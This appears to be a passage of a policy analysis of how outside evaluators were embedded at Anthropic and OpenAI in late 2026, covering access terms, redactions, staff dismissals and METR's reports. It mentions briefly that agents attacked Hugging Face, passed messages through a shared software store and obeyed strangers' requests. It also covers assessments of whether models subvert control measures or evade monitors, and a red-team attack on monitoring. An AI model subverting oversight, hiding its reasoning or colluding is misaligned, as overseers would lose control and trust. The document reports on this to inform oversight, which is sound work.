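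None of the three promises was legally binding. The Accord is voluntary and creates no enforceable rules (Kanchwala, 2026, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*), although it mentions possible future laws. The other two were public statements by chief executives, who can be embarrassed for breaking them but would probably be hard to sue.

The Accord had the most signatories, but a company could satisfy its clause on outside evaluators with much less than employee-like access. When OpenAI signed its first contracts for embedded assessments in November, it presented them as meeting its commitments under the Accord, and Mowshowitz objected that they fell short of what Altman had promised. That month Amodei published a second essay with proposals for legislation. According to *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the proposals include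 embedded evaluators with employee-like access, which would make the September promise a legal duty.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety team. Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni had worked on the company's Hugging Face investigation, and Korbak had been METR's technical contact. Jasmine Wang was a program manager.

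OpenAI said the three safety researchers it dismissed had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" and broken the trust its work required. It later told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, with several clear violations of its information policies (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026). It did not connect the dismissals to METR or to the Hugging Face incident. On 9 October, it said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

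The researchers had published a joint letter the day before. They denied leaking concerns about monitoring OpenAI's Astra model to the news site *The Information*, and denied any wrongdoing in their communication with METR. They feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or giving outside auditors much less access.

Korbak said OpenAI had told him verbally, not in writing, that it dismissed him because of how he had communicated with METR. He replied, "Talking to METR was my job." Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable. According to the letter, he had taken care to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them. Wang said OpenAI's stated reason for dismissing her was that she had accessed an executive's email. She said the company had given her that access for recruiting, and its IT staff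 hadn't acted on her request to remove it.

By 9 October OpenAI had not publicly given the specific reasons for the dismissals. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, wrote that it was not known exactly what information the three had allegedly shared or with whom. *Bloomberg* had reported that some of it concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure. Sharing this could have been a serious leak or an ordinary answer to METR, which was investigating how agents had misused that infrastructure.

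The two sides' statements don't fully contradict each other. An employee whose job is to talk to an evaluator can still hand over something the company has told staff to keep secret. But a company can also write its rules so vaguely that a conscientious employee breaks them while doing that job. To tell which happened, an outsider would need to see the rules that applied to Korbak and what he sent. In Wang's case, the question is whether OpenAI had left her with access she no longer wanted.

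### Why rules for staff matter

METR's investigation depended on OpenAI's staff at several points. OpenAI researchers explained how the company had selected the transcripts. One helped the team check 18.8 million package store entries that were not in the team's dataset. Another mentioned that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in some situations, which the team might not have known to ask about. This training might explain why the agents followed requests from strangers on the board.

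Staff who fear for their jobs will probably answer only the exact question they are asked, as Meta's researchers reportedly did during the 2020 election study. This could happen even if OpenAI had good reasons for all three dismissals, because colleagues who don't know what the three did wrong can't tell which conversations are safe. OpenAI may have sound legal or privacy reasons for not discussing individual cases, but it could still publish what its employees are allowed to tell an evaluator.

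The law offers them little protection. Charlie Bullock of the policy group LawAI, whom Nolan quotes, said that California protects whistleblowers who go to the government, law enforcement or someone inside their company. It does not protect disclosures to private outsiders, and Bullock thought it probably shouldn't. He withheld judgement on the dismissals themselves. Congressman Greg Casar said that OpenAI appeared to be "firing whistleblowers".

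Bullock's view makes sense when an employee chooses an outside group and sends it company secrets, but it is less convincing when the company has invited the evaluator and bound it to confidentiality. A contract could protect employees who answer that evaluator's questions in good faith and within the agreed scope, while leaving the company free to punish deliberate leaks. It could also let the evaluator tell readers if the company removed one of the evaluator's main contacts during an assessment.

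OpenAI kept working with METR, although the three researchers had feared it would stop. METR was one of four organisations in the November programme. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists the programme's protocols, including one on discussions with employees.

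## The terms for evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI, October to December 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised outside evaluators employee-like access, and by mid-November each had made agreements with several organisations. The agreements show more clearly than the promises what the companies would accept, because the two sides had to settle which records evaluators may read, which employees may talk to them and who decides what the public learns.

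### METR, SecureBio and Accenture at Anthropic

On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had started giving employee-like access to a team from METR. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the team's six members work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment. "Employee-like" is vague, since most employees of a large company can't see most of its secrets. 春夏冬's Japanese report, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (2026), gives a more useful comparison: the team can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessment staff.

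The arrangement lets METR vouch for evidence that Anthropic can't publish, and its stated aim is for evaluators to understand the company's systems as well as the company does.

*Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic can make METR remove sensitive information but can't veto its conclusions. This concession was new, as the METR review of 20 October was still subject to a veto. Jurkovic and colleagues had started that review under older terms, and they expected different terms in future.

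Anthropic named SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators, but said only that it was "also working with" them. SecureBio specialises in biological risk, which METR's work on autonomous agents doesn't cover.

Accenture is a consulting company that helps businesses and governments use AI. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), dated 18 September, says Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the work. This will include attacking models to find weaknesses, assessing their alignment (whether they pursue the aims their developers intended) and testing their safeguards. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such work. Anthropic concedes that nobody has settled how to fund independent evaluation, what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report.

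Anthropic was also in early discussions with other organisations, including Hugging Face. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said that access isn't enough without expertise and tests that others can repeat. Her warning applies to embedded work in general, because a test that depends on one company's internal systems is hard for anyone else to repeat.

### Apollo, METR, Goodfire and Transluce at OpenAI

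OpenAI announced its agreements with four organisations on 16 November. Each agreement has its own subject and terms, so the organisations may have different rights.

Apollo Research is sending six people for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). If all six work full time, that is roughly 500 working days in total. The three people who investigated the Hugging Face attack had a combined 18 days at OpenAI's offices.

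Apollo will study whether models try to subvert the measures that keep them, or their successors, under control. OpenAI's announcement, as quoted by Mowshowitz, breaks this into four claims for Apollo to assess:

1. Training did not give models an incentive to subvert.
2. Strong tests and attacks do not bring out subversion.
3. Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
4. Monitors could detect the reasoning behind subversion.

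The third claim depends heavily on the fourth. If a model could plan without leaving readable traces, a clean record of internal use would mean little. Apollo also has reason to examine the first claim closely, because its earlier research with OpenAI showed that as training continues, models can increasingly favour their grader's preferences over users' instructions.

Apollo Research had asked for this format in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), which proposed that developers state their safety claims and evaluators try to verify or falsify them in public. The format also helps with a problem Cotra described in September, that outsiders can't audit a company that makes no clear claims. It doesn't resolve Cotra's second worry, that the field has no settled way to measure whether a powerful model might try to escape human control. Apollo may therefore have a precise claim and still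 lack a reliable test for it.

OpenAI plans two assessments with METR. In the first, METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date (training in which a model tries things and gets rewarded for success), including failures that the company's own tests and monitors missed. METR will see checkpoints, records of what the model did and the monitors' alerts. OpenAI limited the first assessment to this run, but METR sets its own priorities within it. The second assessment, which the two have agreed to only preliminarily, would examine OpenAI's monitoring again. In October, METR published the results of a three-week attack on that monitoring by one of its employees and one from Redwood Research.

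Goodfire studies what happens inside AI models. Its staff will help monitor and debug training runs, and OpenAI says the work is mainly for its own researchers, though Goodfire will also publish some of its findings. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work, and that seems right. Goodfire's work may well make the models safer, but it shouldn't count as a fourth independent check on OpenAI's claims.

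Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will examine the internal tests OpenAI uses to look for deception, manipulation and reward hacking (cheating to get a high score). The pilot will run for six weeks from early December, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. The subject is narrow but well chosen, because a flaw in these tests would weaken every reassuring result OpenAI has drawn from them.

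| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| People and time | Six people, from 15 October | Six people for four months | Staff whom OpenAI has approved, for six weeks |
| Access | Nearly that of Anthropic's own risk assessment team | Selected models, checkpoints, training data, monitoring systems and researchers | A handful of models with their raw reasoning, selected tests, many transcripts and safety documents |
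| Subject | METR's own risk assessments | Four claims about subversion | OpenAI's alignment tests |
| What the company may redact | Any non-public information | Confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| What the evaluator may say about limits | Whether Anthropic redacted anything, and whether findings depended on it | How redactions and refused confirmations affect its conclusions | What access OpenAI refused, and how restrictions affected its conclusions |

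### Seven questions for judging the agreements

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, by Charnock and colleagues, lists seven questions that a company and its evaluators have to answer. The paper addresses risks from a company's internal use of AI, which is also the main subject of the OpenAI pilot.

| Question | Options | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| What do evaluators examine? | Monitoring of internal agents, agents' permissions and security controls, model alignment | All three at least |
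| How do they gather information? | Systems, staff, documents | All three, with the access of employees who assess similar risks or of senior alignment researchers |
| How long do they stay? | A fixed period, a flexible period, continuously | Continuously |
| When do they come? | When the company likes, periodically, after events, unannounced | Continuous work, plus targeted investigations after serious incidents or big changes |
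| What terms apply? | Access rights, security rules, independence, legal protection | Both sides agree all of these in advance |
| What does the public learn? | Nothing, that a review took place, a summary, a detailed report | A detailed report at least every quarter |
| Where do serious concerns go? | Nowhere in particular, a senior employee, an oversight body, a government body | A named senior employee, then the board or another oversight body, and eventually government |

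Anthropic's arrangement with METR comes close to the access that Charnock and colleagues recommend, since both use the access given to the company's own risk assessors as the standard. Charnock and colleagues would also have the company grant any further request unless it has a specific reason to refuse, and tell the evaluator the reason. Transluce's agreement with OpenAI has the opposite default, so Transluce gets further access only if OpenAI agrees to its request.

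Alignment gets the most attention at OpenAI, and monitoring gets a fair amount. None of the four assessments is mainly about what OpenAI's agents have permission to do. This gap is odd because, in July, agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart passed messages through a software store they could all write to.

Six weeks and four months are both fixed periods, whereas Charnock and colleagues prefer continuous work, because models and internal systems change fast and someone should check whether a repair still works after the next change. They accept periodic reviews of flexible length as a stopgap. OpenAI and Transluce plan a fuller assessment in early 2027 but haven't finalised the details. Amodei promised "ongoing" access at Anthropic, which would meet Charnock and colleagues' recommendation if it lasts.

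Apollo's two planned reports would roughly match the quarterly schedule. One will cover training incentives, and the other will cover tests, internal use and whether monitors could detect subversion. Apollo says each will list the questions it couldn't assess, which readers will need to distinguish a finding of no problems from an incomplete assessment.

Charnock and colleagues also want the company to publish a response saying which recommendations it will adopt and how. Transluce's list of terms does not require this of OpenAI, so readers of Transluce's report may never learn whether anyone fixed the problems.

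### What employees tell Apollo

Apollo can't publish information from conversations with OpenAI's employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

To take an invented example, suppose an engineer mentions over lunch that a monitor was off for a weekend in October. Apollo asks OpenAI to attest to this in writing. If OpenAI does, Apollo can publish it, subject to redaction. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can look for the gap in the monitor's logs and publish what it finds. But if OpenAI hasn't given Apollo those logs and refuses a request for them, Apollo can only report that it asked for an attestation and didn't get one.

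There are good reasons for such a rule. An engineer may misremember the weekend or not know that a second monitor was running. Employees may also talk more freely if they know a stray remark won't appear in a public report. And Apollo can publish a formal attestation, so others can later hold OpenAI to it.

The rule is weakest where OpenAI controls both ways of confirming a fact, by deciding whether to attest and which records Apollo may read. OpenAI has the most reason to refuse both when the fact is embarrassing. Apollo's right to disclose the refusal helps, but how much depends on how specific the disclosure is. Readers would learn of a possible gap in monitoring from "OpenAI declined to attest to whether its monitors ran continuously in October", but almost nothing from "OpenAI declined one attestation". OpenAI could ask Apollo to redact the more specific sentence as confidential.

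Under a second rule, OpenAI approves certain employees in advance to speak with Apollo. If another employee approaches the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive, according to NPR. OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak with employees it hasn't pre-approved.

That reply covers cases where Apollo already knows whom it wants to question, but not an employee who wants to raise a problem quietly, because OpenAI would learn who came forward before the assessor learned why. Whatever the truth about the October dismissals, they would probably lead many employees to stay silent under this rule.

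### Models that the public can't use

Transluce will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but the agreement bars it from publishing results about such models, so its public report will cover only released ones. OpenAI's 2025 contracts let testers publish results on unreleased models with its written approval, so the new terms are stricter on this one point. But earlier testers mostly saw models that were about to be released, and a model that a company never intends to release is a more sensitive secret.

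The restriction excludes much of what outsiders would most like to know. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, ran mostly on an internal prototype. If Transluce discovered in December that OpenAI's tests had missed serious deception in a similar model, the public report couldn't include that finding. Readers might assume that a reassuring account of the released models also applied to the internal ones.

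The finding would still reach somebody outside the management, because Transluce will give its complete, unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee. The committee belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit connected with the company, and Transluce calls it independent. This access is the best feature of the agreement, because it prevents OpenAI's staff from keeping a result from the people who oversee them, even if they keep it from competitors and the public.

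Whether this protects anyone depends on what the committee does with the report. Its members could press OpenAI to fix a dangerous model, or they could read the report and do nothing, and outsiders might not be able to tell which they had done.

### Disputes over access and redaction

Transluce can also use the committee to settle disagreements. If OpenAI refuses access or asks for a redaction that Transluce considers unjustified, Transluce first goes to its contact at the company. It can then take the dispute to OpenAI's executives and the committee, and if that isn't enough, raise concerns with the committee directly. Charnock and colleagues recommend sending serious or unresolved concerns to the same committee at OpenAI, and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, at Anthropic. They would eventually add a government body, which neither company controls, for cases where the committee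 or the Trust fails to act.

Most of these agreements give the company a broad right to redact. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic could remove any non-public information, and nearly everything an embedded evaluator sees is non-public. Charnock and colleagues would allow a company only a narrowly defined right to redact sensitive information. Apollo's agreement is closer to that proposal, since it bars the company from redacting a finding simply because it is unfavourable. The company could still make the same redaction if it gave a different reason.

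METR relies on disclosure to make up for Anthropic's broad right to redact. Under the approach to risk assessment that it published on 14 October, METR could tell readers whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the missing material. Readers would then know when a report was incomplete, but they still couldn't see the evidence. Cotra argued in a September essay that the evidence itself should be public, because nobody can develop safety standards out of expert judgements they can't inspect. This soon became a practical problem, because Anthropic redacted METR's first report heavily.

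Disclosure of terms has improved a great deal. In 2025, one of OpenAI's sample contracts made its terms confidential. A year later, Transluce published a list of its terms before starting work and promised to report every request for access, OpenAI's answer and the effect on its conclusions. It will document its working conditions using AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of twelve research organisations.

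The AI Evaluator Forum had set out its demands in an open letter with more than 100 signatories, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The Forum asks that evaluators keep full editorial control and disclose their conflicts of interest, methods, findings, access and terms. It also asks that companies embed several organisations and let them say where they disagree with one another or with the company's staff. Both companies have recruited more than one organisation, but OpenAI has assigned its four organisations to different subjects, so they will seldom test the same claim and readers may rarely see two evaluators disagree.

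### Payment, vetting and cooling-off periods

Transluce and its staff take no payment from OpenAI, though OpenAI covers computing, devices and desks. METR doesn't accept fees for its evaluations either. The Forum's letter is less strict. It forbids payment that depends on the findings and says evaluators shouldn't have other significant commercial business with the company. A nonprofit can meet the second condition more easily than a large consultancy can.

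When evaluators work for free, a company has one fewer way to reward a favourable report. But somebody else has to pay their salaries, which favours organisations with generous donors.

Each Transluce employee who takes part needs OpenAI's approval. OpenAI may screen them for problems with security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. These are sensible grounds, though a company could also use them to keep out a critic. Transluce has promised to publish OpenAI's refusals of access but hasn't mentioned rejected staff. It could report the number rejected in a single line.

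OpenAI's protocols also include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. The cooling-off periods matter most for METR, which has people inside Anthropic while it prepares to study OpenAI's largest training run. METR could use separate teams, but then it would lose some of the benefit of seeing how two companies handle the same problem.

### OpenAI's pilot and Altman's promise

Transluce says its access "is not comparable" to the employee-level access that Sam Altman promised in September, although embedding will let it see information that outside evaluators generally haven't had. Apollo describes its access as "scoped". Seven weeks earlier, Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) had argued that meaningful testing requires access equivalent to an employee's. The pilot falls short of that standard, and Apollo seems to know this, since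 it chose the title *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*.

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors had very narrow scopes and that only two of the four seemed "to really be allowed to talk to employees". None of them could read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work. This access matters because employees who talk freely can point out things an evaluator has overlooked and would not have known to request.

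Tomek Korbak, one of the three dismissed researchers, called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to walk back quietly. Korbak has a dispute with the company, but he was also METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation and knew what the investigators needed.

Mowshowitz gives OpenAI more credit. He considers all four organisations good choices and the investigations valuable, and notes that OpenAI did all of this voluntarily. He also finds it plausible that the pilot meets OpenAI's commitments under the White House Accord. But he objects that OpenAI cited the Accord and left out Altman's much stronger pledge, which makes the pilot look like a retreat. He hopes the pilot will lead to fuller access.

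OpenAI's spokesperson, Gaby Raila, said that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that the company expects to deepen these relationships. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the assessors would get deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models, chosen for their importance to key safety claims.

This is a reasonable defence of starting small. A company that has just had a serious security failure has reason to be cautious about letting several new teams browse its systems, and a list of relevant records may be enough for Transluce's narrow question. The lack of standards is a weaker excuse. Anthropic also said in September that standards were lacking, but a month later it gave METR nearly the same access as its own risk assessors. By November OpenAI could also have consulted the Forum's letter and Apollo's principles. None of this explains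 why Altman promised employee-level access, and the critics are right that OpenAI hadn't delivered it by early December.

### Universities and civil society groups

Neither company named a university, although academics developed much of the case for deeper access. They also didn't name any digital rights groups, consumer organisations, trade unions, groups representing children or disabled people, or any of the African institutes that Adan and colleagues studied.

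The terms partly explain why universities are absent. An academic would have to spend weeks or months on site, submit to the company's vetting and perhaps leave out the most interesting result. A doctoral student can't easily build a thesis on findings about an internal-only model. Small civil society groups would also struggle to lend staff without pay.

The companies heavily influenced which subjects were assessed, and money and secrecy don't explain that choice. OpenAI's four assessments all concern whether models behave as intended during training and internal use. This question is urgent after the Hugging Face attack, but the assessments don't cover harm from a chatbot's medical advice or from a safeguard that fails in Kiswahili. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warned in September that a badly designed system of outside assessment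 could neglect the harms that most affect people, or protect AI companies more than the public.

The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil society organisation, belongs to the AI Evaluator Forum, but *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) describes it as one of a few exceptions in a membership drawn largely from one network of AI safety organisations. Embedding more of the Forum's members may therefore add few new points of view.

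A civil society group could contribute without access to model weights, by helping choose the questions or by reading a draft report and pointing out people the tests leave out. Transluce says that embedded assessments can't replace other forms of public oversight and that it will support wider access for other researchers.

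## What evaluators inside the companies could publish, October to November 2026

METR published three reports on Anthropic between 20 October and 5 November 2026, all critical of the company. Anthropic could still veto publication when METR wrote the first report, but it removed nothing. It could redact the other two but not block them, and it cut most of the best evidence from one. METR had much deeper access by then, so it had more confidential information to draw on and Anthropic had more to redact.

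### Low risk, mainly because the models were limited

The October review covers the misalignment section of Anthropic's August risk report. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the internal version of that report, and they call their review relatively lightweight. They made minor changes after hearing Anthropic's comments but kept all their conclusions.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) supports its case with eight claims. For example, Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities (the ability to do harmful work unnoticed) and very unlikely to have severe hidden misalignment throughout their behaviour. It also expects its safeguards to prevent catastrophe in many of the remaining cases.

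Jurkovic and colleagues agreed, as their best guess, that the risk had been low in July 2026. But they agreed mainly because of the models' limited capabilities rather than Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

A verdict that depends on limited capabilities goes out of date as models improve. Anthropic lists as one limitation of its argument that relevant capabilities might change suddenly as models grow. Two weeks after the review, METR estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before, which shortens the time the October verdict stays reliable.

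The internal report also contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version. These led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers learned this without seeing the examples, which is much more useful than a general notice that something is missing and gives an attacker very little help.

METR may have left out relevant material even though nothing was redacted. Its staff knew what Anthropic had kept out of the public version, so they could omit it from their own draft.

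Evaluators could also say publicly that a safeguard had failed. On 22 October METR announced that it and Redwood Research had found several novel vulnerabilities in a joint attack on OpenAI's internal monitoring.

### Eleven weeks of records and interviews

METR's main report of 5 November estimates how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. The estimate is not a test of a safeguard, but it matters for safety because a company whose AI helps build the next AI may reach dangerous capabilities before its protections are ready. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for such acceleration.

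The report is still a good test of the publication terms, because Anthropic's right to redact covers any non-public information and would apply equally to a report on a misuse filter or on the monitoring of agents. The test is unusually hard, though, because ways of building better models faster are among an AI company's most valuable secrets. Anthropic might well cut less from a report on a filter.

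Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half people working full time. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power used in training, staff numbers and AI use. As usual, METR took no fee but accepted free use of the company's models, mostly to analyse data.

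*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR received more access than it expected, though Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models and was not given the chance, so it relied on Anthropic's records and what staff told it.

The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines results from many benchmarks. METR compared how fast the scores rose before and after October 2025. METR dated an unreleased model by the day most Anthropic employees could start using it.

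| Estimate | Speed compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement, for well-specified tasks | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it |
| Benchmark index, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Benchmark index, other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Benchmark index, with models from all developers | 1.4 times |

The confidence interval in the main analysis covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the uncertainty from the choice of models or the assumed relative difficulty of the benchmark tasks. Brinsa reports that most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well, so the wider range is probably the better guide to how much the benchmarks alone can show.

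METR offered two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been understated, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

Interviewees gave different accounts of the cause. One researcher said staff used to leave some ideas untested because each took a day or two to code, and that with AI they now tested many more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal Slack polls, employees said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR was right to treat this as very loose evidence, because an engineer who writes code 12 times faster may still have to wait for the same training run.

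METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, but thought other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025.

The deep access clearly improved the published estimate. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at released models could have argued that progress jumped once and otherwise continued at the same rate. The internal models' scores, which only Anthropic could have supplied, make that argument hard to defend.

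AP (2026) left some of METR's caution out of the summary line of its story, telling readers that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. METR's estimate applied to well-specified tasks, which have a clear goal and a gradable result, and it is uncertain how far the gains extend to more open-ended work.

### The table of missing evidence

METR could freely state its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative in reaching them.

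METR's report includes a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Every redaction that mattered to the conclusions appears in the table or in a note at the relevant point in the text. METR warns that some redactions are hard to describe clearly without revealing the redacted information, so the descriptions may be vague.

This is an improvement on the four-company pilot in the spring, when companies removed some supporting details without telling readers. Readers can now tell which conclusions have published evidence behind them and which rest mostly on METR's word. The benchmark estimate has published evidence, so other researchers can dispute METR's assumptions. METR also found no bottleneck that would keep progress from accelerating further, but Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. That analysis may matter more for predicting the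 next year than the estimate of current speed.

Readers can't judge from a table of this kind how strong the missing evidence is. Mowshowitz thinks METR is implying that its full case is stronger than the one it could print. That may be so, but METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to put it all together. The METR team wasn't unanimous about the main estimate either. When people who have seen the same evidence disagree, a reader who hasn't seen it can't tell whom to believe. METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

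### Two versions of the August report

In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, which METR could read, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. According to Brinsa, the company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

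METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of the company's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. It thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". That seems right, because 0.03 is tiny compared with the uncertainty in any of these estimates, and the public sentence made Anthropic sound safely below a threshold it may already have crossed.

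METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published with the main assessment, concludes that the August report understated the acceleration. METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold by then.

The disagreement had started in May, when METR objected that Anthropic's argument overlooked how much AI could speed up research before fully automating it. By August Anthropic had updated its threshold for automated research, and the disagreement turned to whether the company had reached it. After reading the November assessment, Cotra, whom Mowshowitz quotes, thought Anthropic had already passed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

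On 10 November, five days after METR published its reports, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. It did so in an amended S-1, the document a company files with US regulators before selling shares to the public. Anthropic said it based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. METR's criticism may have hastened the announcement, though Anthropic might have been about to make it anyway.

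Only someone with both versions of the August report could have noticed the difference in tone. Anthropic had the right to redact METR's comparison, because the private version was non-public, but it let METR publish it. This is the best evidence so far that the company doesn't use that right to hide embarrassing information.

### Why Anthropic cut the evidence

Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, defended the redactions on X. Brinsa reports that he acknowledged they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster.

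Anthropic's explanation can be read as a safety argument. In September, Dario Amodei had called on the industry to slow down, and named AI's growing role in building AI as the first concern. If a faster race is dangerous, teaching competitors how to speed up adds to the danger.

The argument could just as easily be commercial. Suppose, to invent an example, that the redacted evidence described a way of letting AI agents prepare training experiments overnight, which had halved the time needed for each improvement. A rival could copy the method within weeks, so publishing it would both speed up the race and erase Anthropic's lead. A company that cared about only one of these effects would cut the same paragraph. Readers can't tell which reason weighed more, and quite possibly the people who made the decision couldn't either.

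The two motives would lead to different behaviour in other situations. A company worried mainly about speeding up its rivals would have little reason to keep the evidence from people who don't build AI and can keep a secret, such as a government institute or a second team of outside scientists. It could also publish the evidence once competitors had found the same methods. A company protecting its commercial position would be warier of sharing it, because a government may use what it learns to regulate. The journalist Kelsey Piper proposed that Congress subpoena Anthropic. Mowshowitz supports the idea, arguing that Congress should want to see METR's full report and whatever else the company knows. Anthropic's response to a confidential request of that kind would be better evidence of its motives than its redactions are.

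The reason is also very broad, because almost any fact about how a leading company works might help a competitor a little, including the design of its monitoring system or the number of people who read the alerts. If Anthropic applied the same standard to a report on its safeguards, it could justify cutting a lot. A narrower rule might require the company to explain, at least to the evaluator, how a competitor would use each detail it wants to cut.

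### Published evidence or a trusted verdict

The redactions intensified an argument about what outside evaluators should produce. Cotra had set out one side in the September essay, six weeks before METR's report. Cotra thinks the field most needs far more concrete evidence about the risk of losing control of AI and about what companies do to manage it. On this view, an outside investigation should resemble science more than auditing, with investigators forming hypotheses, looking for ways to test them, and publishing as much of the evidence as they can. Other scientists would still have to trust that the investigators weren't lying, but wouldn't have to trust their judgement on hard questions.

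Cotra expects three benefits from this. Companies would learn about one another's safety methods in enough detail to try them, which they rarely can now because sharing such details privately with a competitor is legally and socially difficult. Scientists outside the industry could help set standards, and they would probably balance safety and speed differently, since they have less to gain from going fast. The public could also judge the evaluators, which would make it harder for a company to get away with hiring a friendly one.

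The first benefit conflicts directly with Anthropic's reason for redacting, because Cotra wants competitors to learn from published evidence and Anthropic cut the evidence to prevent that. The conflict is less severe for evidence about safeguards, where Cotra's argument is strongest, since everyone is somewhat safer when a rival copies a better way to monitor agents. But a rival that copies a better way to speed up research may increase the danger, so the argument is weakest for the kind of evidence that METR collected in the autumn.

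Cotra accepts that evaluators will never be able to publish everything, because their time is limited and companies will insist on some redactions. The report on the Hugging Face attack, for instance, had an appendix on methods but didn't include the team's prompts or code. Cotra still thought that a careful reader could interpret the report's findings about as well as its authors could, but readers of the November assessment could not do the same.

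Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions but accepts them if there would have been no report without them. This view is reasonable because, without METR, the public would have had only Anthropic's statement that the speed-up was "not yet" a factor of two. It is much better to have a verdict from people who aren't paid by the company, have seen its private data and are open about what they can't disclose.

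When Anthropic announced METR's access in October, it said evaluators would "share evidence and reasoned conclusions" in place of the information it couldn't publish. METR's assessment contains plenty of reasoning and some important evidence, so Anthropic didn't break its promise, but readers might have expected more evidence relative to the reasoning.

Asking readers to trust a verdict without seeing the evidence works best where experts already agree on how to reach one. Investors accept an auditor's opinion without seeing the invoices because auditors follow common accounting rules and a regulator can inspect their files. There are no agreed rules for measuring how much AI speeds up AI research. METR's benchmark estimates ran from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on choices that reasonable people could make differently, and it settled on about two partly because of evidence it couldn't show. Judgement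 is a large part of such a finding, so withholding the evidence does more damage than in an ordinary audit.

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence*, published on 24 September 2026, raised the related problem that companies had promised outsiders access to their operations, but someone still had to make sure the results would be useful. METR's autumn work supports the title's distinction between access and evidence. METR had excellent access by any earlier standard, but a scientist outside Anthropic still can't check the finding about bottlenecks, and a count of desks, laptops and weeks on site wouldn't show that.

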